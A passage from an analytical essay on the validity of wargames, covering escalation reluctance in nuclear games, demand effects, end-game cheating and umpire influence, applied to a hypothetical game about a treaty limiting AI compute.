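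Longer play gives people time to settle into a role. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience has about as much effect as tripling the payments, or more. But the RAND mathematicians' game was designed to run for two weeks and still produced atomic wars, so time alone does not make players careful. Long games also take a lot of labour. The last round of the social scientists' game used nearly all the working time of 13 people for a month. At that rate, the 29 quiet games needed to support a 90 per cent chance that the compute limit would last thirty years would take about 31 person-years.

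Varying the stakes in a shorter game would be cheaper. Camerer and Hogarth recommend running a task with different levels of payment when earlier evidence is mixed, and Fitzgerald's argument implies that researchers should vary the payment and the feature they are studying in the same experiment. The compute game would then need four groups, one for each combination of announced or surprise inspections and paid or unpaid play. If payment changes how much surprise inspections reduce cheating, the organisers should not rely on the figure from unpaid games. If it makes no difference, the figure is somewhat safer to use, but only for stakes as small as those they could afford to test.

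## Do players avoid escalation more than leaders would?

Escalation reluctance is players' tendency to avoid the most violent or irreversible moves. If players are more reluctant than real leaders, a wargame will make a dangerous future look safer than it is. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because American officials played games in which they could use them during much of the Cold War, and the government kept the records.

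### Twenty-six Cold War games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. The players included senior officials and military officers, among them McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The opponent had nuclear weapons in some games but not others. After a game, the participants discussed at length why they had made their decisions. Governments rarely release such discussions about real crises, but the officials who declassified the wargame files mostly wanted to protect facts about weapons.

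Pauly found that the players generally decided against using nuclear weapons. To learn why, he searched the records for five kinds of reason. Ludvik, in his review of the article, gives these counts:

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | What players worried about or believed | Games in which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy would retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | The weapons were not needed or would not work well | 9 |
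| Reputation | Their reputations would suffer | 8 |
| Ethics | Using the weapons would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Use would set an example for others | 1 |

Many games contained more than one reason. Ludvik later puts the number of references to ethics at two, but it is small either way, and he concludes that few policymakers can have felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. That conclusion depends on people saying aloud what restrains them, and an official who thinks a strike would be immoral may still tell colleagues that it would not work. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes moral hesitation to RAND players who did not voice it in the surviving records.

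Participants in one game, DETEX, said it "had been designed to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small tactical nuclear weapons. The players making American policy still used none, and explained that they never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack.

DETEX is useful evidence because the result went against the designers' setup, so the players were not just following the scenario. But the players may have judged correctly that the weapons would not help, in which case real officials would probably have judged the same, or they may have been unwilling to use nuclear weapons whatever the scenario offered, and then found a practical reason. To tell which, someone would have to run the game again with weapons that plainly would stop the attack and see whether the players used them.

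### Missing scenarios and doubtful codes

Ludvik admires the study but thinks readers cannot tell how surprising the restraint was. Even the online appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis" for the first game, POLEX I. If Soviet troops were crushing an uprising, NATO would probably have stood by, as it did over Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and nobody would expect a nuclear strike. If NATO and the Warsaw Pact were already fighting, restraint would be much more surprising.

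This affects how much we could learn from any count of nuclear use. Suppose players had used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, or about 8 per cent. If only ten of the games gave players a serious reason to consider a nuclear strike, the rate in those ten would be 20 per cent. The other 16 would be like runs of the compute game in which every firm was already content to stay under the limit.

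Ludvik also questions about a quarter of Pauly's decisions on how to classify what players said. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, participants saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the game's limited fighting and also worried about escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, while Ludvik would count it as practicality too. Ludvik would also consider counting the DETEX explanation, which Pauly called ambiguous, as practicality. With both changes, practicality could appear in 11 games, almost as many as deterrence.

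Fear of retaliation protects only countries that can retaliate. A belief that nuclear weapons are impractical could protect other countries too, but only until someone finds a use for the weapons. Fear of retaliation could be enough by itself, since it was the only reason players gave for holding back in five games. Practicality was the only reason in one, SIGMA I-64. Players always gave reputation, ethics and precedent alongside some other reason, so we cannot tell from these games whether any of them would restrain a leader by itself.

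### Officials and students

Undergraduates at Stanford University played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials. Ludvik regards this as one of the study's firmest results. The difference matters because much recent research on nuclear restraint relies on surveys of the public. The Belfer Center's notice for a talk by Pauly, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

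The gap could have several causes. Officials knew more about what nuclear weapons do and how allies would react, and they would take that knowledge into a real crisis. They were also playing in front of colleagues who might remember a reckless move. That pressure is a feature of the game and would lead an analyst to overestimate their caution outside the game. Cautious people may also be more likely to reach high office.

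Organisers cannot assume that expert players resemble the real decision-makers. Anderson (2022), a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that it is not unusual in US strategic wargames for a colonel, or an even more junior officer, to play a senior civilian leader. He says that most civilian national security leaders seldom or never take part. A compute game in which junior analysts play heads of government would have the same weakness.

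### Games that did escalate

Proud Prophet, played at the National Defense University in Washington in June 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war. Its players included people from the State Department and the CIA, teams from many of the major military commands and an officer nominated by each service chief, according to the archive catalogue *Twentieth Century War Games*. They tested proposed responses to the Soviet military build-up at a time when advocates were proposing limited nuclear war and demonstration nuclear strikes. Rautenbach credits the game with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

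The game's evidence about reluctance to escalate is hard to interpret, partly because the Defense Department blacked out much of its report on the game when declassifying it. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, therefore relies mainly on other accounts, including Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age* and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber. Also, players who have come to test a strategy of limited nuclear strikes may launch them for the sake of the test.

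In some exercises, planners, rather than players, decide whether to escalate. Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983, ended with the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Before the exercise began, NATO's supreme commander decided to reduce its level of nuclear exchange, according to an after-action report published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. The exercise is therefore not evidence that players choose to escalate.

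The best-documented recent case is a set of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, described in *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024). The project, a joint effort of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the game 15 times with 85 participants, about a third of them senior officers, officials or scholars. Teams played the military commanders of China, the United States and Japan. Each turn covered three and a half days, and probability tables determined the outcomes of battles.

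The Chinese teams usually did well at first and then lost much of their landing fleet. In 12 of the 15 games, they faced defeat on Taiwan, typically between the third and fifth weeks. Many of them feared that defeat could bring down the Communist Party, and seven turned to nuclear weapons to rescue the invasion. They typically used between 12 and 30. What happened next depended on the American team:

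| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | How the war ended |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | 2 | Ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | Ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| Attacked Chinese cities, or targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war, with hundreds of millions dead |
| Attacked Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the position before the war |

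An American team also used nuclear weapons first in one game, because heavy early losses had wrongly convinced it that it was losing. Two Chinese teams opened the war by setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disrupt electronics. The researchers counted these cases separately. Matthew Cancian writes in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that the games' potential for escalation surprised the researchers as well as the players.

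Players have also used nuclear weapons in other Taiwan games. In an Atlantic Council exercise described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Chinese side struck the American air and naval bases on Guam with two very large nuclear weapons. In two exercises at the Center for a New American Security, the Chinese team used a nuclear weapon in the one set in 2030, when its arsenal was more developed, but not in the one set in 2027.

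### Why the two sets of games disagree

Cancian and colleagues warn that their games do not show how likely nuclear war is, and the reason is how they designed them. They cast the players as commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes but not order them, and told them that their political leaders would weigh the political and moral questions. The organisers played those leaders and approved every request, without telling the players they would, because they wanted to see as many nuclear exchanges as possible.

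Players can recommend a strike more easily when they think someone else may refuse it than when they have to order it themselves. The seven Chinese requests are therefore evidence about what commanders might propose when a war is going badly. Pauly's games come closer to showing what political leaders might do. Cancian and colleagues think leaders would veto a strike more often than they would order one against military advice.

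In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but not in practice, and suggests that scenarios leave out the political difficulty of using them. The Taiwan games deliberately left out much of that difficulty. They also put most Chinese teams in an extreme position, because the model of the fighting tended to produce early Chinese success and then setbacks. Some of the Cold War games may never have reached such a position.

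Organisers could find out how much the political role matters by replaying the Taiwan game with a second group of players as the heads of government, free to refuse. Suppose 12 games in the new version reached the same crisis and the leaders allowed a strike in only one, compared with seven of 12 in the original. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 3 per cent of the time. This would show that playing a political leader makes people more reluctant to allow a strike, but not that they were as reluctant as an actual leader would be.

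### Bias or accurate finding?

No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Players who refuse to use them are acting as leaders have, so the simplest interpretation is that their games portrayed leaders accurately. If so, the Taiwan games are the ones that need explaining.

The historical record is weaker support than it looks, because leaders have seldom been seriously tempted to launch a nuclear strike. If there have been ten such crises, a number historians would dispute, and none led to nuclear use, the formula used earlier for quiet games gives an upper bound of 26 per cent per crisis. If players used nuclear weapons in, say, 8 per cent of similar crises, real leaders could be three times as likely to do so and still have used none in those ten. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about forecasters,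 who would need many instances of nuclear use and near misses before they could tell whether their probabilities were accurate.

The same work cites an official estimate that differed greatly from the players' behaviour. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Russia withdrew its troops from the city that November, so the estimate was never tested. An encirclement would have resembled the Taiwan games, with a leader facing a humiliating defeat that nuclear weapons might prevent.

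Nuclear powers have lost wars without using nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. This is evidence of restraint, although neither defeat threatened to destroy an army within weeks or bring down the government at once.

Real leaders could also be less restrained than players because they are under more strain. Pauly and McDermott argue that it would be irrational to carry out a nuclear threat in the face of massive retaliation, but that a leader acting on emotion or psychological bias might do it anyway. Anderson quotes Robert Kennedy as saying that the pressure of the Cuban missile crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some of the president's advisers and overwhelmed others. Wargame players are unlikely to be overwhelmed in this way. But real responsibility might make a president more careful than any player.

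The most direct evidence on whether players' caution is a bias or an accurate finding would come from comparing how the same people acted in games and in real crises. Bundy, for instance, played in the games and advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, for which White House tapes and minutes survive. If he and others like him regularly urged bolder action in the real crisis than in the games, the games would have understated the danger. But few officials have left records of both, and the games simulated different crises from the ones those officials faced in office.

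Researchers could also have players act out real crises with the names changed, as Green did with commercial disputes. The leaders in the real crises ordered no nuclear strikes, so researchers would learn more by comparing smaller steps, such as raising the alert level of nuclear forces, moving weapons closer to the front or asking the military for strike plans. The United States raised its alert level during the Cuban missile crisis and again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. If players facing the same situations hardly ever raised theirs, that would be a sign of bias, and it would be reasonable to suspect that they are too cautious about larger steps as well.

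A third method is to change something that should matter under only one of the explanations. Players should become bolder when they can send orders secretly to the umpire if they hold back because their colleagues are watching, and when the enemy cannot retaliate if they hold back because they expect retaliation. A real leader would presumably also become bolder in the second case. DETEX made nuclear use less risky and the players still refused, which fits the second explanation poorly. However, they said the strikes would not have achieved anything.

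The biggest gap is in evidence about top leaders. A study reprinted on the website Republic of Agora (2025) examines how US presidents have responded to having sole authority over nuclear weapons, and its researchers knew of no earlier work that compared the presidents systematically. If officials are more reluctant to escalate than students, and presidents more reluctant than officials, then even the cautious players in Pauly's games were less cautious than a president would be.

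The players' reluctance to escalate matches the historical record of political leaders who were not facing a catastrophic defeat, so there is no good reason to call it a bias. The Taiwan games suggest that commanders might ask for nuclear weapons when a leader does face such a defeat, and there is too little history to show whether the leader would refuse.

### Why a hidden data centre is different

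This finding does not show that players would be as reluctant to break the compute limit, because the three most common reasons for avoiding nuclear strikes in Pauly's records apply poorly to a secret breach. Nobody can retaliate against a data centre they have not found. A secret training run might achieve a government's aims, whereas the Cold War players doubted that nuclear strikes would. A government's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the breach.

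The less common reasons for avoiding nuclear use also have less force when the choice is whether to build a hidden data centre. Building one kills nobody and breaks no eighty-year tradition of restraint. A nuclear strike is a single decision that everyone in the room recognises as momentous, whereas a hidden data centre takes a series of smaller ones, such as buying land, ordering chips through an intermediary and delaying an inspector's visit. Each has an innocent explanation, and the government can stop or reverse the project at any point.

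Players in nuclear games have been much more willing to take hostile steps when those steps are quiet or kill nobody directly. In the second scenario of Schneider and colleagues' cyber game, few teams used nuclear weapons, but most teams that had a cyber weapon used it. In the Taiwan games, two Chinese teams began their nuclear use with a burst high in the atmosphere, which did not destroy a city. One of the American teams facing them did not respond at all.

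The reluctance may matter more for the state that discovers a breach of the agreement. That state might have to decide whether to sabotage the data centre, bomb it or impose sanctions that would hurt its own economy. Players avoid violent, irreversible steps like bombing, so a team in this position might only protest and ask for talks.

If other teams expect such a mild response, they will be more willing to cheat. If real governments expected to lose three times what they could gain, then by the earlier formula they would cheat only if they put the chance of discovery below 25 per cent. Players who expect to lose only half of what they could gain would cheat whenever they put that chance below about 67 per cent. The players' reluctance to escalate would then make the compute limit look less stable than it is.

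Players' caution could also hide a danger. If a real government would bomb a rival's data centre over a breach of an agreement, a breach in the 2040s could start a war, while a game with cautious players might end with a new round of inspections. Analysts would need to report decisions to cheat separately from decisions to respond, because one game could overstate how often states would cheat and understate how violently others would respond.

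## What changes when players recognise the kind of story they are in?

Players in a wargame about the compute limit know things that no head of government could know. They know that a crisis is coming, because nobody organises a wargame in which nothing happens, and that someone will probably cheat on the treaty. They also know that the organisers have a question they want to answer and that the session will end at a set time.

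Genre knowledge is what players already expect of a game like this from earlier games, fiction or well-known scenarios. It can affect their choices even if they take the stakes seriously and are no more cautious than a real leader would be. They may aim for the result the organisers seem to want, copy a plot they know, exploit rules they learned in an earlier session, or cheat because the game is nearly over.

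### Guessing what the organisers want

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that volunteers treat an experiment partly as a puzzle. They try to work out its purpose and then behave in a way that supports it, often without realising they are doing so, because they want the study to succeed. He called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". These include rumours, what the recruiter said, the setting and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a lecture can tell that the researchers expect their scores to change.

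Orne's pilot studies show how far volunteers will go to be helpful. Each volunteer received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on every sheet, and was told to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Volunteers who had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces also carried on for hours, and later explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. However, the groups had only three or four people, and the task measured obedience more than volunteers' guesses about its purpose.

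Larger studies have since tested the guesswork directly. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, respondents decided whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied whether that country was a democracy. Telling randomly chosen respondents what the researchers expected to find did not make the results any more favourable to the hypothesis. Adding a 25-cent bonus for supportive answers increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but made no clear difference among people from a commercial survey panel.

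*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result from 2,254 people. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about but not how they behaved, even when they were dividing money. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks. They estimated bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and called typical effects "probably modest".

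A broader review found more variation. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies. On average, participants moved a small distance towards the hypothesis (0.21 standard deviations), but the plausible range for any one study ran from a moderate move away from it (0.46) to a large move towards it (0.89). Orne thought that subtle cues influence people most. He suspected that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they move away from the hypothesis.

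Suppose teams with no idea what the organisers expect would cheat in 30 per cent of games about a compute limit, and that willingness to cheat follows a bell curve. If the teams learned that the organisers expected the limit to fail, the average effect in the meta-analysis would raise cheating to about 38 per cent. At the ends of the range of effects, cheating would fall to 16 per cent or rise to 64.

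### Why a room of players may differ from a survey

Mummolo and Peterson note that, in theory, demand effects are least likely in automated experiments such as online surveys. In a laboratory, much of the signal comes from the researcher's manner, and survey respondents never meet the researcher. Many respondents were also inattentive and could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses inattention as an explanation, which it attributes to a researcher named Sood. If it is right, the surveys show less about people who are paying attention.

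Wargame players mostly pay attention, as the comparison of online players and survey respondents in Schneider and colleagues' cyber game showed. They spend hours with the organisers, may notice which moves the facilitators write down, and talk to each other. About a third of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents picked the right hypothesis without any help. If each member of a five-person team had the same chance, at least one would guess correctly about 87 per cent of the time and could tell the others. This overstates the problem a little, since some respondents must have guessed correctly by luck.

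In *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of ways military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) warn that players often change their behaviour when officials from their own service or agency are watching, or when they know who will read the report. A diplomat playing a government in the compute game might keep the agreement because her own ministry supports it.

The surveys tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between answers to two versions of a question. If it had raised or lowered the answers to both versions equally, the researchers would not have counted that as a demand effect. For the compute game, their finding is therefore more reassuring about a comparison of announced and surprise inspections than about a count of how often the agreement failed.

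### Following a known plot

A player can copy a story without wanting to please anyone. Someone who has read many novels in which treaties collapse may have the government he plays cheat because governments in those novels do.

Some borrowed plots are realistic. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and a player who remembers this is using evidence about how states behave. But stories are a biased sample of history, because a treaty that states keep makes a poor plot for a thriller. The United States, Russia and Britain, for example, have not exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since they agreed to stop in 1963. Players who learned about treaties from thrillers will therefore expect too many betrayals.

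Players who care about AI safety may have the opposite habit. The players in one online session of Intelligence Rising, the AI race game described earlier, published accounts of it. The United States team led years of in-game negotiations that produced an agreement to stop most AI capabilities research. One member of that team later admitted that nothing in the game had given them a reason to prefer cooperation and they simply liked the idea. They had also wavered between acting as a real administration would and playing an altruist who had got into government. If enough players in the compute game did the same, the limit would look more stable than it is.

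Such commitments may not last until the end of a game. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI in the game an explicit choice to delay over safety concerns. No team chose to delay, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. This result is more informative than repeated delays would have been, because it goes against the players' likely bias. It is still not strong evidence about real firms, since the game has victory conditions and a team that waits may lose.

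The same game also contains a possible cue to defect. When the players agree to a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect, and usually at least one defects. At least one of four parties would defect in more than half of games even if each had only a 16 per cent chance of defecting. The question reminds everyone that cheating is possible and suggests that the organisers expect some of it. Real officials would raise the possibility themselves, but a facilitator who instead asked each team for its secret orders would learn which teams had thought of cheating unprompted.

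### Using what earlier sessions taught

Experienced players know both how the game works and how the story usually goes. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game formerly used for training. Its turns normally covered two minutes, but the computer switched to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. The officer kept his radars off until he saw the switch, a warning no captain would get at sea, then turned them on and shot at the missiles.

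In the published session of Intelligence Rising, the person playing China had played before and began making secret moves on the first turn. A team won by staying three points ahead of every other team for one round in any of four kinds of power. China started one point ahead of the United States in cyber power, so the player built up that kind of power in secret while negotiating in public. They had asked to play China because they expected the others, who had joined the same AI safety programme, to want a happy ending and to be easy to outmanoeuvre.

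When China came close to winning, the American team agreed to ignore a breach of the agreement by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's player then went beyond what the Americans had accepted and began work on human-level AI. China attacked the company, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

The outcome alone doesn't show that agreements to limit AI research are fragile. A scoring rule pushed the Americans to cheat, and no real government would lose everything because a rival was three points ahead for one round. The experienced player's other advantage does have a real counterpart, since a government with decades of practice in arms control could also build up its capabilities quietly while appearing cooperative. When an experienced player finds a winning move, analysts should ask whether it would still work if they changed the scoring.

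Inexperience also caused trouble. Alphabet's player wanted to do the research secretly but did it openly because they did not understand how secret actions worked. The game master thought it reasonably plausible that a real company could have hidden the work. In the compute game, a new player's clumsy attempt to cheat could make inspectors seem more effective than they are.

### When no future remains to protect

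Governments often keep agreements because they want the benefits to continue. On the last turn of a game, players have no future benefits to protect, and they face no consequences for a breach that inspectors would discover the next year. Delta Vector (2026), a hobbyist game designer's blog, describes how players who know when a game ends can leave their troops exposed to seize an objective on the final turn, although the enemy would destroy those troops on the next one. Players of SIGNAL, discussed earlier, also knew that nobody could retaliate after the fifth round.

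The earlier arithmetic can show how the temptation grows. Suppose that a firm would gain *G* by cheating undetected, would lose a penalty *P* at once if inspectors caught it, and would also lose *v*, the benefit of the agreement, in each of the *r* turns that remain. Cheating then looks worthwhile if the chance of discovery, *q*, satisfies

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *P* + *r* × *v*).

In a six-turn game where *G* is 6, *P* is 2 and *v* is 2, the firm should cheat on the first turn, with five more to come, only if it puts the chance of discovery below 33 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent by the fourth turn and 75 per cent on the last. A firm that puts the chance of discovery at 55 per cent will therefore comply for four turns and cheat on the fifth, even though the agreement and the inspectors have not changed. If its rivals foresee this, they have less reason to comply on the fourth turn,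 so cheating can spread to earlier turns.

Seccia (2019) notes that when an interaction has a fixed length, the parties know both when it will end and that it will not end earlier. Knowing that it will not end earlier also helps a team cheat in the compute game, because the team can enjoy the benefits of compliance until a date it chooses.

If the compute agreement itself expires after thirty years, governments will face the same temptation to breach it in year 29 that players face near the end of a game, and a game that covers the expiry should let players act on that temptation. A breach in year 12 that happens because the session is about to end is an artefact of the game. Analysts can often tell the two apart by checking whether the team's notes mention the agreement's expiry date or the time on the clock.

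### Hiding the end, the purpose and the plot

Organisers can conceal when a game will end by rolling a die after each turn and stopping on a six. The expected number of remaining turns is then always five, so in the example the threshold for cheating stays at 33 per cent throughout. However, about 60 per cent of games would stop before the sixth turn, and so would not cover all thirty years if each turn represented five. Delta Vector also warns against having no end at all, because players can then ignore their objectives and just destroy the enemy. In the compute game, a rich firm might wait for its rivals to go bankrupt. A published range, such as four to nine turns, would avoid both problems, although players who reached the ninth turn would know it was the last.

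Organisers can also disguise the scenario by renaming the states and firms, as Green did with his disputes, or by replacing computing with an invented technology. This hides the familiar plot, but it also prevents players from using what they know about chips and data centres. Hiding the question the game is meant to answer may work better. If the teams also have to deal with an election, a trade dispute and a chip shortage, they cannot easily tell that the organisers are mainly interested in the limit.

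Players may see through attempts to hide a game's purpose. Orne said that psychologists were so well known for hiding their purpose that students distrusted even those who were honest. *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject* (Cook, Bean, Calder and colleagues, 1970) offers some reassurance, because participants' performance was not biased in the condition where researchers presumed that suspicion was greatest.

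Players who know little about AI or wargames would be less likely to copy familiar plots or reuse old tricks. But they make beginners' mistakes, and they resemble the officials who would run the agreement even less than experts do. A practice game on an unrelated subject would teach them the rules without teaching them the story. Organisers who use experienced players can change the scoring between sessions so that old tricks stop working.

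In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects in experiments. Organisers who doubt that their design is enough can measure the effect by telling different groups that they expect opposite results, as Mummolo and Peterson did in one of their tests. In the compute game, they would tell half the teams that they expect the limit to hold and the other half that they expect it to fail. If the two groups cheat about equally often, guesses about the organisers' purpose probably matter little. But reliably detecting a difference between cheating rates of 35 and 55 per cent would take nearly 190 games, more than four times as many as Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on.

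An easier check is to ask players afterwards what they thought the game was meant to show. Orne suggested comparing these answers with what people did. If teams' beliefs about what the organisers expected predicted cheating better than the type of inspection did, those beliefs probably drove the result. He warned that the answers are often unreliable, because participants know that admitting they saw through a study may spoil their results, and researchers would rather not hear it. He called this a "pact of ignorance". Someone with no stake in the game should therefore ask the questions, before the organisers explain what they were testing.

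## How much of the outcome do the designers and umpires decide?

Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games for senior officials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and 1960s, pointed out in 1984 that a game's most important prediction is made before play starts, when the designer chooses the situation the players will face. Play then proceeds as if the world had reached that situation. At MIT, experts wrote the scenarios to be plausible to other experts. Bloomfield thought that designers had biased results through their choice of situation, sometimes for experimental or bureaucratic reasons and sometimes frivolously.

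A game can show what follows from a starting point, but it can't show how likely the world is to get there. Suppose the compute game opens with one state's economy stalling, as in the earlier example, and that the government's team cheats in 60 per cent of games. Suppose also that such a situation has a 10 per cent chance of arising, and that a government in calmer circumstances would cheat 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance of cheating is then

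0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105,

or about 10 per cent. If the situation had an even chance of arising, the figure would be about 33 per cent. The game supplies only the 60 per cent. The organisers would have to estimate the chance of the crisis from something else, such as how often economies have stalled in the past.

Bloomfield still thought games worthwhile because they can show in detail how a situation might develop and why. But an author who believes in the compute limit might start the game in a prosperous year with trusted inspectors, while a critic might start it in the middle of a crisis. Both could run many games honestly and still get the results they expected.

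### The umpire as a player

The designers' influence continues after the opening scene. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that in a free game, each of the umpire's rulings also creates the next situation the players face.

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual ways of umpiring become unreliable when a problem is new and there is little experience or data about it, as with a regional nuclear conflict. He blames the mistakes of treating umpires as impartial controllers when they are "dominant players", and of making the players' decisions the game's main product. In the compute game, a team playing a firm controls only that firm, while the umpire may control the inspectors' luck, the smugglers' reliability and the reactions of every country without a team.

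The earlier arithmetic shows how much power this gives the umpire. Suppose a secret data centre is worth 10 to a firm if nobody finds it and costs the firm 15 if the inspectors do. Cheating pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10 / (10 + 15), or 40 per cent. If the umpire sets the chance at 20 per cent, cheating is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = +5.

If the umpire sets it at 80 per cent, cheating is worth

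0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10.

If the umpire gives inspectors a low chance of catching cheating in one game and a high chance in another, sensible players who know the chance will cheat in the first and comply in the second. The organisers might report that the agreement collapsed in the first game and held in the second, but each result mostly reflects what the umpire assumed about inspectors.

The umpire's assumption need not be extreme to have this effect. Suppose each turn covers five years and the umpire estimates the chance of detection one year at a time. A 9 per cent chance each year gives about 38 per cent over the turn, which makes cheating worth the risk, but 11 per cent gives about 44 per cent, which is enough to deter it. That difference of two percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty about how good inspectors will be in the 2040s.

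The umpire also decides how the other parties punish a breach. If the umpire has them impose sanctions that double the firm's loss to 30, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 25 per cent. Players in a free game may not know these numbers at first, but they will learn from the rulings. A team that sees a rival's clumsy smuggling go unnoticed in the second turn has good reason to try something similar in the third.

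In a 2001 military exercise called Unified Vision, American umpires assumed that future American sensors would find the opposing force's deeply buried missiles. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the umpires told the opposing commander that the United States had destroyed all 21 of them, although the American commander had never known where they were. The command that ran the exercise then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported the command's ideas about how to fight.

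### How much rulings vary

Few researchers have measured how much a game depends on its umpire. Epstein (2026) did so with AI umpires in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. He took 378 moves from nine games about an incident in which AI agents broke into a company's servers. For each move, a player had stated the chance of success, and the umpire set a target that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept the moves and dice rolls the same and changed only who set the target. In one case, a move that succeeded under the written rules failed when an AI umpire judged it freely, because the umpire set a higher target.

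Of the 378 moves, 271 succeeded under the written rules and 279 under a panel of four AI umpires. But the panel reversed 40 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. When Epstein asked a single AI umpire to judge all the moves a second time without a rulebook figure to start from, its second ruling contradicted its first on 14 to 16 per cent of them. The rate was only 3 to 6 per cent for umpires that started from the rulebook figure and adjusted it.

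If human umpires behave similarly, inspectors could discover the same number of data centres in two runs of the compute game but catch a rich firm in one and a desperate firm in the other, and the two games would then develop differently. Epstein deliberately excluded this effect by giving the players a fixed script, so they could not react to the new rulings. He also measured only how much rulings vary, without trying to show which were right. The written rules were consistent but generous. They gave moves an average chance of success of about 74 per cent, when the players had claimed only about 59.

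### Games that look sound and mislead

In 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for military analysts, held a meeting on wargaming. One of its working groups started from the hypothesis that the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker" (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). An obviously bad game does less harm, because nobody acts on it.

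Half of the group imagined trying to mislead a decision-maker and listed ways to do it. They could choose the wrong number of turns for the question, leave out an important alternative, put supporters of the idea on the umpiring team, or drop inconvenient episodes from the report. A game about the compute limit could mislead in all these ways by accident. Its designers might leave out countries outside the agreement to reduce the number of staff needed, and recruit a treaty negotiator as umpire because she knows the subject.

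The group cited a study of scientific fraud that found three conditions in nearly every case: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce their experiments exactly. Wargames often meet all three. The group stressed that these conditions do not prove that anyone cheated, and that people who distort a game often sincerely believe they are right. Its list comes from the experience of 17 practitioners, who did not count how often sponsors or designers distort games.

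Downes-Martin warns in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor may try to influence a game. A government that had just signed the compute agreement would prefer that it held in the game, while a firm that wanted to escape it would prefer that it failed. An organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI might want either result, depending on whether it was asking for a treaty or for something stronger. Designers can also produce the result they want through the goals they assign to players, a recurring issue in exercises on advanced AI.

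### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented case of umpires reversing a result is Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It involved 13,500 personnel, cost $250 million and tested ideas for fast, high-technology warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force, which represented a country like Iraq or Iran.

The American side began with an ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, writes that the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, while Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says it sank 16. Van Riper said it took five to ten minutes. General Buck Kernan,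 whose command ran the exercise, then told the umpires to refloat the fleet.

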